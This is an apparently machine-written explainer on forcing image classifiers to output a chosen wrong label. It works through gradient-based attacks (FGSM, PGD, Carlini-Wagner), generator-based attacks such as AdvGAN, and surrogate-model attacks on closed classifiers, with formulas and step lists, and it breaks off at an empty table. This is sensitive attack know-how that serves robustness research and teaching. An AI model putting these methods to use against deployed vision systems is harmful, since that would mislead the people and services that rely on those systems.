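# Forcing image classifiers and GAN-based systems to give a chosen wrong label

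## Classifiers, GANs and what a targeted attack is

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox". Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, calculated change to a picture can make such a network output a wrong label. The attacker can often choose that label, so that a photograph in which people still see a cat is labelled "dog". The change is called an adversarial perturbation, the altered picture is an adversarial example, and an attempt to get one particular wrong label is a targeted attack. Attackers also use generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image-producing model introduced in 2014, to make altered pictures. Defenders use GANs to clean pictures up, and some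 attacks are directed at the GAN itself.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a photograph of a cat as a grid of whole numbers. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, so a picture of 800 by 600 pixels holds 1.44 million numbers.

The classifier turns these numbers into a raw score for each label, called a logit. In the simplest design, a linear classifier, every label has its own weight for each number in the picture, and the logit is the weighted sum plus a constant. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a picture of only four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 437.9. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat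 score is −96.8. Raising the first pixel's value by one would add its weight to each score, 1.5 for dog and only 0.2 for cat.

A neural network stacks many such layers, with a simple non-linear function between them, so the effect of one pixel depends on the rest of the picture. For a given picture, one can still calculate how much a very small change to each pixel would change each logit. Most attacks rely on this list of sensitivities, called the gradient.

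Logits can be any size and either sign, so the classifier converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Li and colleagues use the logits 5.1, 3.2 and −1.7; suppose they belong to "cat", "dog" and "fox". The exponentials are 164.0, 24.5 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.87, 0.13 and roughly 0.001. The highest logit always gives the highest probability, so the output is "cat".

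The probabilities must add up to one, so a classifier with these labels divides the total among cat, dog and fox even when the picture shows a teapot. The handwritten-digit classifier in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) labelled an entirely black image "1" and an entirely white one "8". The 0.87 above is a share among the listed labels, not a measured chance that the photograph shows a cat.

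Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a loss over many labelled photographs. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. For the cat photograph it is 0.14; if the correct label were "dog", it would be 2.04. A targeted attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to reduce the loss for the attacker's label. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, checks which direction of change raises the probability of "cat", and pushes the picture a little in that direction.

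### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Write x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one, C(x) for the label the classifier outputs, and t for the target class, meaning the wrong label the attacker wants. A targeted attack looks for an x′ that satisfies two conditions:

C(x′) = t and D(x, x′) ≤ ε

D measures the distance between pictures, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. An untargeted attack keeps the second condition but relaxes the first to C(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the two goals this way too. If the classifier labels the altered cat "fox", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but an attack with the target "dog" has failed. When there are only two labels, the two goals are the same. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, so an untargeted attack can succeed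 with any of 999 labels, while a targeted attack needs one specific label.

For a targeted attack to succeed, the target's logit must overtake that of every other label. Carlini and Wagner write this as a margin, the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit, which the attack has to reduce to zero. For the cat photograph above, the margin is 1.9 if the target is "dog" and 6.8 if it is "fox". The margin gives a rough idea of why some targets are harder than others, but a larger margin does not always mean a harder attack, since some logits respond more strongly to small changes in pixels.

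Some researchers fix the maximum change ε in advance and count how often the attack produces the target label t. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest change that produces t and report its size.

Both versions of the definition use the distance between the original and altered images in place of the requirement that people still see a cat. This rests on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what a picture shows.

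### What a budget of 8/255 means

The two most common distances are norms of the difference between x and x′. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 first, so that they run from 0 to 1.

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, up or down, which is about 3 percent of the range. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid picture. All the values may change at once, each in its own direction.

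An L2 budget limits the total change to a picture, not the change to each pixel. Turning one pixel of a greyscale picture from black to white gives an L2 distance of exactly 1. Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet attack targeted Inception v3, which takes colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. An L2 distance of 1 spread evenly over those numbers changes each by about half a step, while changing each by the full 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 16. Budgets in different norms are therefore not comparable, even when their values are similar.

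Neither norm tracks human vision closely. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three copies at the same pixel distance from it, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm limit. They still consider these limits useful for testing, because a classifier that fails under a small, well-defined change will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

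### How a GAN works

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator, G, takes a latent vector z, a short list of random numbers, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the image came from the training data. (This D is unrelated to the distance D above.) The paper compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

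Training alternates between two steps:

1. Draw a batch of latent vectors, let the generator turn them into images, and draw an equally large batch of real photographs. Adjust the discriminator's weights so that its output rises on the photographs and falls on the generated images.
2. Draw a fresh batch of latent vectors. Keep the discriminator fixed and adjust the generator's weights so that the discriminator's output on the generated images rises.

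Both steps act on the same quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real photographs x in the first term and over latent vectors z in the second. The discriminator's step raises V and the generator's step lowers it, so the objective is called min-max, the minimum over G of the maximum over D. If the discriminator gives every photograph 0.9 and every generated image 0.1, V is about −0.21. As the generated images come to resemble the photographs, even the best discriminator does worse. When the two distributions match, it outputs one half for every image, and V equals −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that it reaches this value only when the distributions match perfectly.

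The proof assumes networks with no limits on what they can represent, and the paper acknowledges that it does not carry over to real networks. In practice, a generator may collapse and output the same image for many different latent vectors. Early in training, the discriminator also rejects the generator's crude images with near certainty, so the second term of V is almost flat and the generator gets hardly any gradient. The paper's remedy is to train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

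The generator never receives a real photograph. It learns only from gradients that pass back through the discriminator. An attacker can add an animal classifier to this setup so that the gradients push the generator towards images that the classifier labels "dog".

### Two meanings of "adversarial", and four roles for a GAN

The "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" refers to a training contest between two networks that belong to the same developer, not to an attack. An "adversarial example" is an input made to fool a model. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed this confusion in the original GAN paper, pointing out that adversarial examples come from optimising the input to a classification network and are not a way of training a generative model. They did see a connection, in that adversarial examples show a network can confidently recognise a class in an image that has none of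 the features people would look for. This suggested to them that training a generator against a discriminator might be inefficient.

An ordinary GAN does not label images as cats or dogs. Its discriminator outputs a single number that rates whether an image is real or generated, so a cat photograph and a dog photograph can both score 0.95. A conditional GAN takes a label as an extra input and can generate a dog on request, but it still does not label a photograph it is given. So "spoofing a GAN into calling a cat a dog" makes sense only if the system includes a classifier. The classifier may be a separate network that receives the GAN's output or, in some GAN designs, an extra discriminator output that predicts the class.

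Within such a system, the GAN can be the attacker's tool. In AdvGAN, for example, the generator takes in a cat photograph and is trained to output a perturbation that makes the classifier output "dog". The GAN can also be the target, when someone alters the photograph or latent vector fed into it so that it produces the wrong image. A classifier or a person then has to judge whether the result is a dog. It can be a defence, as in Defense-GAN, which replaces an incoming photograph with the closest image its generator can make before passing it to the classifier. This procedure is called purification. Finally, the GAN can be a source of training data for the classifier, in which case it is not used once the classifier is in operation.

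### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Changing the input to a finished model is "evasion", which includes both targeted and untargeted attacks on classifiers. Tampering with the training data or the model is "poisoning", a separate subject.

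The taxonomy has three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and can therefore compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. Some services return scores for the labels, while others return only the final label. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker can also compute the perturbation on his own surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target model.

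Withholding a classifier's scores makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. If a model outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", the attacker can see whether each small change to the image raises the "cat" score. Outputting only "airplane" hides that feedback, but as OpenAI pointed out, the model still gives the label "cat" to every image that it labeled "cat" when it showed scores.

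White-box access is a strong assumption, and Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks more practical. They justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues go further, arguing that anyone evaluating a defence should assume the attacker knows how it works, a long-established rule in cryptography known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

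### Reading a success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and that rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

The choice of target alone can move an attack's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Carlini and Wagner ran the fast gradient sign method, a quick single-step attack, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. It succeeded on all of them when any wrong label would do, on 2 percent when the target was a random wrong label, and on none when the target was the most difficult one. Their own L2 attack reached 100 percent in all three cases, but the average distance from the original image rose from 0.32 to 0.96 to 2.22. They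 counted an attempt as a success however much it changed the image, so the added difficulty shows in the distances, not in the success rate.

The choice of pictures also affects an attack's success rate. A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time already mislabels a fifth of its inputs, so an untargeted attack succeeds on those without changing them. A perfect white-box success rate on one network does not show whether the same pictures would fool a network whose parameters the attacker has never had.

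Laboratory attacks with full access to a classifier show whether an attacker can force a chosen wrong label within a given perturbation budget, and trained generators show whether a network can learn to produce the necessary changes for new photographs. Attacks on closed classifiers test how well this works without access to the parameters. Experiments on generative models test whether a GAN can also be made to fail, and trials on commercial services test whether products in everyday use fail in the same way. Tests with printed objects add the effects of cameras, distance and light, while incident reports provide evidence on whether anyone attacks real systems for gain. Only studies with human observers can check that people still see a cat, and analyses of causes address why attacks can produce a label as specific as "dog". Attacking a defence again can show that it fails but can't prove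 that it works. Benchmarks rank defences under one fixed set of attacks and one budget, and a proof covers all perturbations within its stated bound but no others.

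## Laboratory attacks with full access to the classifier

The attacks in this section all start from the classifier's gradient, which an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate, but they use it in different ways. Researchers published the main methods between 2013 and 2017, and laboratories still use refined versions in 2026.

### A worked example: from cat to dog

Suppose a linear classifier labels 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, each stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The dog logit minus the cat logit is then a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose every weight in that sum is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the sum is −0.5 for a certain photograph, so the cat logit is higher.

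The attacker may change each value by at most ε. To help "dog" as much as possible, he raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes adds 0.01 × ε to the score, and together they add

3,072 × 0.01 × ε = 30.72 ε

The dog score equals the cat score when 30.72 ε is 0.5, so ε is about 0.0163, or 4.2/255. Pixels take whole-number values, so in practice the attacker needs 5 steps out of 255.

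If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. A change of the same size aligned with the weights moves it by 0.96, about 55 times as much.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an image has n pixel values and the average weight has size m, a change of ε per pixel, aligned with the weights, moves the score by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of pixels. They tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At an ε of 0.25, a large change that still leaves such digits readable, its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. Because there were only two labels, every error also gave the label an attacker would have chosen.

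Suppose there is a third label, fox, whose score is only 0.2 below cat's, and the fox-minus-cat weights are of similar size. An attacker who wants any wrong label needs an ε of 0.2/30.72, about 1.7/255. An attacker who wants "dog" needs two and a half times as much, because he cannot accept the nearest wrong label. He also has to keep dog's score above fox's. If his change raises fox's score by more than 0.2 relative to cat's, the output is "fox" when dog's score reaches cat's, and he must find a different change or use a larger ε.

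### The first targeted attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation problem. For a picture x with m pixel values and a target label l, find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The quantity ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the change. The condition f(x + r) = l requires the classifier f to output the target, and the condition on x + r keeps every pixel value valid. The label condition is hard to work with, because the output jumps from "cat" to "dog" with nothing in between and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the classifier's loss for the target label, which changes smoothly:

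minimise c |r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss falls as the target's probability rises, and the constant c sets how heavily the method penalises changes to the picture. If c is very high, the best solution leaves the cat almost untouched and the label stays "cat". If c is very low, the label becomes "dog" but the change is larger than it needs to be. The method therefore searches over c for a small change that still produces the target, using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to solve the problem for each value. The result is an approximation because a neural network's loss has many local minima. The method would give the exact answer if the loss had only one.

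The same objective also covers untargeted attacks. The attacker replaces the target label's loss with the negative of the correct label's loss, which pushes the picture away from "cat" without specifying which wrong label it gets (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*).

Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled them "ostrich", and showed a random selection of the results. The distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 pictures by the paper's root-mean-square measure, or about 1.7 steps out of 255. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51 percent right after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them almost unreadable. Calculated changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

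### One step towards the target

Solving an optimisation problem for every picture was slow in 2014. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one gradient. Their version raises the loss for the correct label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave the version that aims at a target t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

J(x, t) is the loss for the target label, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full ε. The minus sign makes the move lower the loss. For the linear cat-and-dog classifier, this formula gives exactly the change worked out above. In a neural network, the gradient is accurate only close to the original picture and may be different once every pixel has moved by ε.

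Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect on Inception v3 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The target for each picture was the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. One step of 2/255 cut accuracy from 78.4 to 30.8 percent, but larger single steps hardly helped, with accuracy at 27.2 percent for 8/255 and 29.5 percent for 16/255. When they moved in steps of 1/255 and recalculated the gradient each time, accuracy fell to 23.3 percent at a total change of 2/255, 1.8 percent at 8/255 and 0.7 percent at 16/255. These figures measure only how many pictures kept their correct label, so they don't show how many received the target label.

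*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which introduced the multi-step version, targeted the least likely label to produce more striking mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an airplane. ImageNet has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that an untargeted attack may only confuse the two, which is easy and fairly harmless.

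### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of this multi-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Aimed at a target t, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, t)) )

Here xₖ is the picture after k steps, α is the step size, and Π, the projection, returns the picture to the allowed range. To turn a cat into a "dog", the attacker proceeds as follows:

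1. Start from the original photograph or from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for "dog" at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original, below 0 or above 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check whether the label is "dog".

If a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, four upward steps bring the value to 128. A fifth would make it 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 126. The one-step method moves the value straight to 128 and has no later step to correct it.

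PGD can still get stuck at a picture that no small step improves. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the untargeted version from 100,000 random starting points for each of five pictures of digits and small objects. The resulting pictures were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though isolated better solutions might exist. The experiment used small pictures and measured the loss for the correct label, so it is only indirect evidence about targeted PGD.

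### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy's search for the smallest change, but replaced the loss with the logit margin. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

δ is the change to the picture, and ‖δ‖₂² is its squared L2 norm. Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i, so the difference inside f is the logit margin, which reaches zero when the dog logit rises to equal the cat logit.

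The number κ (kappa) sets how far dog must lead before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f stops at zero, and the attack can then improve only by shrinking the change until dog barely wins. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until dog leads by 5, which makes its probability about 148 times that of the runner-up. A higher κ therefore gives a more confident wrong label but requires a larger change.

The constant c multiplies the label term, so it sets how much reaching the target label counts relative to keeping the change small. In Szegedy's formula, c multiplies the size of the change instead. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that still produces the target label usually works best, and they used 20 rounds of binary search to find it. They kept pixel values valid by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimising w. They then rounded the pixels to whole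 intensity levels and repaired any picture that lost its target label because of the rounding.

Logits worked much better than probabilities. In a comparison of seven objectives on handwritten digits, the logit margin reached a random target every time. The same margin calculated from probabilities reached a random target 44 percent of the time and the hardest target only 18 percent. When a classifier is nearly certain of "cat", the probability of "dog" is close to zero and barely responds to small changes in the image, so the optimiser has almost no slope to follow. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is far too large once the slope steepens, and the search no longer keeps the change small.

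This difference explains why Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated defensive distillation, which had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Distillation made the network's logits roughly 100 times larger, so the computer rounded the probabilities to exactly one and zero, and the gradients to zero. Small changes to a picture could still produce the wrong labels, but the earlier attacks needed the gradients to find those changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached its target on every picture. For random targets on small colour photographs, distillation raised the average L2 change only from 0.33 to 0.60.

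### Easy, random and hard targets

Carlini and Wagner reported each result for three choices of target label. In the average case they picked a wrong label at random. In the best case they attacked every wrong label and kept the one that needed the smallest change, and in the worst case they kept the one that needed the largest. On ImageNet they sampled 100 of the labels to save time.

Their L-infinity attack made the classifier give the target label for every picture in all these settings. The table gives the average size of the largest change to any pixel value.

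| Pictures | Labels | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 33/255 | 41/255 | 59/255 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 10 | 2.3/255 | 3.3/255 | 4.8/255 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1,000 | 1.0/255 | 1.5/255 | 2.6/255 |

The one-step method's success depended much more on the target label. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 99 percent of pictures with the easiest target, 51 percent with a random one and 1 percent with the hardest. Taking many small steps instead raised all three rates to 100 percent.

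The extra change needed to force a chosen label also depends on how one measures it. On ImageNet, the hardest target label required 2.5 times as much L-infinity change as the easiest, and about 7 times as much L2 change. When Carlini and Wagner counted altered pixels instead, the easiest target required 48 and the hardest 5,200, out of 89,401 in the picture. An attacker has far more freedom to choose the label when adjusting the whole picture slightly than when changing only a few pixels.

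These results are for networks from 2016 and earlier. The CIFAR-10 network mislabelled about a fifth of its pictures before any attack, which lowers its average for the easiest target.

### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

A successful attack proves that an adversarial picture exists, because anyone can feed the picture to the classifier, read the label "dog" and measure the distance to the original. But an outsider might not have been able to find it, because every step of PGD uses a gradient that the attacker calculates from the classifier's parameters. Random search is a poor substitute. In the linear example, random changes at nearly twice the necessary budget closed only about a thirtieth of the gap. Szegedy and colleagues likewise described adversarial pictures as "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around the original.

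A failed attack proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state formally that the distance an attack returns is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would work. They run many attacks on each picture and keep the shortest distance found. Some runs aim at a particular wrong label, but only to steer the search, and any error counts as a success. A "targeted run" in such a test is therefore not evidence that the attacker can choose the label.

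In an October 2026 experiment, an attack failed to find solutions that existed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks under an L1 budget, which limits the total change to a picture. A budget of 20 allows 20 values to go from minimum to maximum, or 1,275 values to change by 4 steps each. They added a cap on how much any single value could change and ran three untargeted attacks on two widely used ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Without the cap, the attacks succeeded on 86 to 90 percent of the pictures that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, and on 64 to 76 percent for ViT-B/16.

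One of the three, a PGD-style attack called APGD, succeeded more often against ViT-B/16 with a cap of 32/255 (78.75 percent) than without a cap (63.5 percent). Every picture that the cap allows was also available without it, so the uncapped attack must have failed to find pictures that would have worked. Against ResNet-50, running uncapped APGD five times raised its success rate on 700 pictures from 88.7 to 92.4 percent.

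Shirian and colleagues also tested an attack that ignores the cap during the search and trims the finished change to fit. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a cap of 16/255, it succeeded on 3.8 percent of pictures, compared with 91.9 percent when the same attack respected the cap throughout. This is why PGD projects after every step, which lets the optimiser make up for a limit on one pixel by changing others.

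### Chosen labels on recent models

Shirian and colleagues count any wrong label as a success in all their attacks, so their rates do not measure how often an attacker can force a chosen label such as "dog". This distinction does not matter for detectors that sort photographs from AI-generated images, because they have only two labels, "real" and "fake", and any wrong label is therefore the chosen one. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports PGD attacks at 8/255 on five such detectors. Three of them could no longer separate real from fake at all, and the other two mislabelled nearly every image. The paper proposes a rival method, which is a reason to show these detectors at their worst, but PGD at this budget is a standard test that was not designed against them.

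In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) directly measured how hard it is to force a chosen label on classifiers with more labels. They trained 192 networks on pictures of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The networks included ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. Each set had the same content at every resolution, so the researchers could separate the effect of image size from that of subject.

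Higher resolution made attacks easier. Against the CLIP-based classifier on vegetable seeds, untargeted attacks reached 90 percent success with a root-mean-square change of about a third of one pixel step at the lowest resolution and about a tenth at the highest. A stored picture cannot hold a tenth of a step, so a real attacker would instead have to change roughly one value in a hundred by a full step. Targeted attacks needed somewhat more distortion than untargeted ones, but the gap narrowed as resolution rose.

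That seems to conflict with the sevenfold L2 difference that Carlini and Wagner found on ImageNet, but ImageNet has 1,000 labels, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used 10, 15 and 30. On the ten labels of CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's hardest target needed only three times the L2 change of the easiest. A small increase in difficulty with 30 labels therefore doesn't show that the increase would be small with 1,000.

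Networks trained to resist attack are harder to force to a chosen label. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures. With changes limited to 8/255, their attack made the network give the chosen wrong label to 36.8 percent of the pictures it had labelled correctly. Carlini and Wagner had reached every target on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with smaller average changes.

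Jung and Szyller suspected that such an average hides pictures that are much easier to attack. Before training, they selected the 1 percent of training pictures closest to being mislabelled and gave each one its most plausible wrong label. After training, they ran 20 steps of targeted PGD on the pictures for which the network had learned the wrong label, with the original label as the target. The attack restored the original label in 91.1 percent of cases at the same budget of 8/255. Because the target was the correct label, this figure measures how often the attack reversed errors rather than how often it forced them. It does show that a network that resists most targeted attacks on ordinary pictures can almost always fail to resist them on pictures selected for their vulnerability.

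## Experiments with generators trained to fool a classifier

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack start over with each picture, so the work of getting one cat classified as a "dog" doesn't help with the next photograph. Since 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks that take any photograph and output an altered version in a single pass.

### From optimising pictures to training a network

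For a single picture x, a targeted attack looks for the perturbation δ that gives the lowest loss J(x + δ, t) for the target label t. A generator G with weights θ replaces these separate searches with one search over its weights:

minimise over θ: E[ J(x + G(x), t) ]

E is the average over the training photographs. In each round, the generator outputs a perturbation for every photograph in a batch, and the classifier scores the perturbed photographs. The loss is then backpropagated through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, to update the generator's weights. The attacker needs the classifier's gradients only during this training.

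Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained such generators without a discriminator. Their loss has one term for the distance between the original and the altered picture, multiplied by a constant β, and one term for the label. The label term takes the classifier's probabilities for the original picture, raises the target label's probability to 1.5 times the highest, and rescales them all to add up to one. If a photograph scores 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for dog, and the target is "dog", the generator is trained to make a picture that scores 0.5 for dog, 0.33 for cat and 0.17 for fox. Because cat stays in second place, the picture needs less change than if the generator were trained to reach a dog probability of one.

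The experiments used ten generators trained on handwritten digits, one for each target label. With a high β, three generator designs got the classifier to give the target label on 62 to 69 percent of pictures. Lowering β tenfold raised this to 89 to 96 percent but made the results look less like the original digits. At an intermediate setting, the average success rate was 82.5 percent, but all ten generators succeeded on only 283 of 1,000 digits.

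The generators worked much less well on classifiers they had not been trained against. One that succeeded 82.5 percent of the time on its own classifier succeeded 8 to 29 percent of the time on four others, including one with the same architecture. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on the other two from 16 to 35 percent and from 29 to 64 percent. Later researchers built generators specifically to fool classifiers not used in training.

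On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked the Inception ResNet v2 classifier with four target labels. One generator got a photograph of a dog labeled "volcano" by adding a few orange dots to the dog's face. Another learned to add almost the same faint piece of a soccer ball to every photograph.

### AdvGAN and its three losses

AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adds a discriminator. The generator takes in a cat photograph x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The sum x + G(x) then goes both to the discriminator, which judges whether it looks like an unaltered photograph, and to the classifier under attack. The full loss is

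L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

where α and β set the weight of the second and third terms.

- **Target class.** L_adv is the classifier's loss for the target label. In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's logit margin with κ = 0, which stops rewarding the generator once "dog" draws level with the next label.
- **Realism.** L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]. This is the ordinary GAN objective with altered photographs in place of invented ones.
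- **Size.** L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]. If c is 1, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.8 costs nothing and one of 1.3 costs 0.3.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much each part of their loss contributes, using handwritten digits and letting each pixel change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A generator trained with the full loss made the classifier give the target label on 98.3 percent of pictures. The rate fell to 91.1 percent without the discriminator, and to 86.2 percent with only the target loss and a plain L2 penalty, a combination much like Baluja and Fischer's loss.

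The gap between the last two figures makes sense, because a plain L2 penalty discourages even changes well within the limit. It is harder to see why a realism loss should help fool a classifier. Xiao and colleagues suggest that pictures closer to real ones may make stronger attacks, but they show the gain on one small dataset. When Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues added a discriminator loss to their generator in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), their results got worse.

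AdvGAN did poorly against classifiers trained on perturbed pictures with their correct labels, succeeding 6 to 19 percent of the time on digits and 14 to 29 percent on CIFAR-10. The attacker trained the generator against an undefended classifier and did not know about the defence, so a better-informed attacker might do better.

### Why updating the copied model matters

AdvGAN needs gradients, which a closed classifier does not provide. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate model to imitate the closed classifier's outputs, a process called distillation, and attacked the surrogate. In the static version they trained the surrogate once, on ordinary pictures, and left it fixed. In the dynamic version they repeated two steps:

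1. Keep the surrogate fixed and train the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Send the generator's latest pictures to the closed classifier, along with ordinary ones, and train the surrogate to match the answers.

On CIFAR-10, the static version succeeded on 10.3 percent of pictures against one closed classifier and 13.3 percent against another. The dynamic version succeeded on 78.5 and 81.8 percent, respectively.

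A surrogate trained only on ordinary pictures can agree with the closed classifier on all of them and still respond differently to perturbed ones. The generator learns to change pictures so that the surrogate labels them "dog", including some that the closed classifier still labels "cat". The dynamic version also trains the surrogate to match the closed classifier's outputs on those pictures, so the generator has to find changes that work on both.

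The results on digits fit this explanation. The static version succeeded 87.3 percent of the time against the one closed classifier that had the same architecture as the surrogate, but only 30.7 and 66.6 percent of the time against the other two. The dynamic version succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against all three, but it has to query the closed classifier throughout training, and the classifier's operator could notice or limit those queries.

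### One pattern for every picture, one generator for every label

Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators against Inception v3 and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They rescaled each perturbation so that no pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The average success rate for ten randomly chosen target labels was 89.1 percent.

They also trained generators to produce a single universal perturbation, one fixed pattern to add to every photograph. The generator receives the same random input each time, so it can't adapt its output to the photograph. The average success rate fell to 52.0 percent, although the pattern for "soccer ball" worked on 74.1 percent of photographs. The patterns contained shapes that resembled the target class. An attacker who has such a pattern no longer needs the classifier or the generator.

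Each of these generators serves only one target, so an attacker who wants to choose freely among 100 labels has to train 100 of them. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2020) removed this restriction in *AI-GAN* by giving the generator the target label along with the photograph, and they drew targets at random during training. Their discriminator has a second output that predicts the picture's correct class and is trained on examples from a separate built-in attack. The generator has to fool this second output as well as the classifier.

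| Generator | Pictures | Largest change per pixel value | Targets per generator | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
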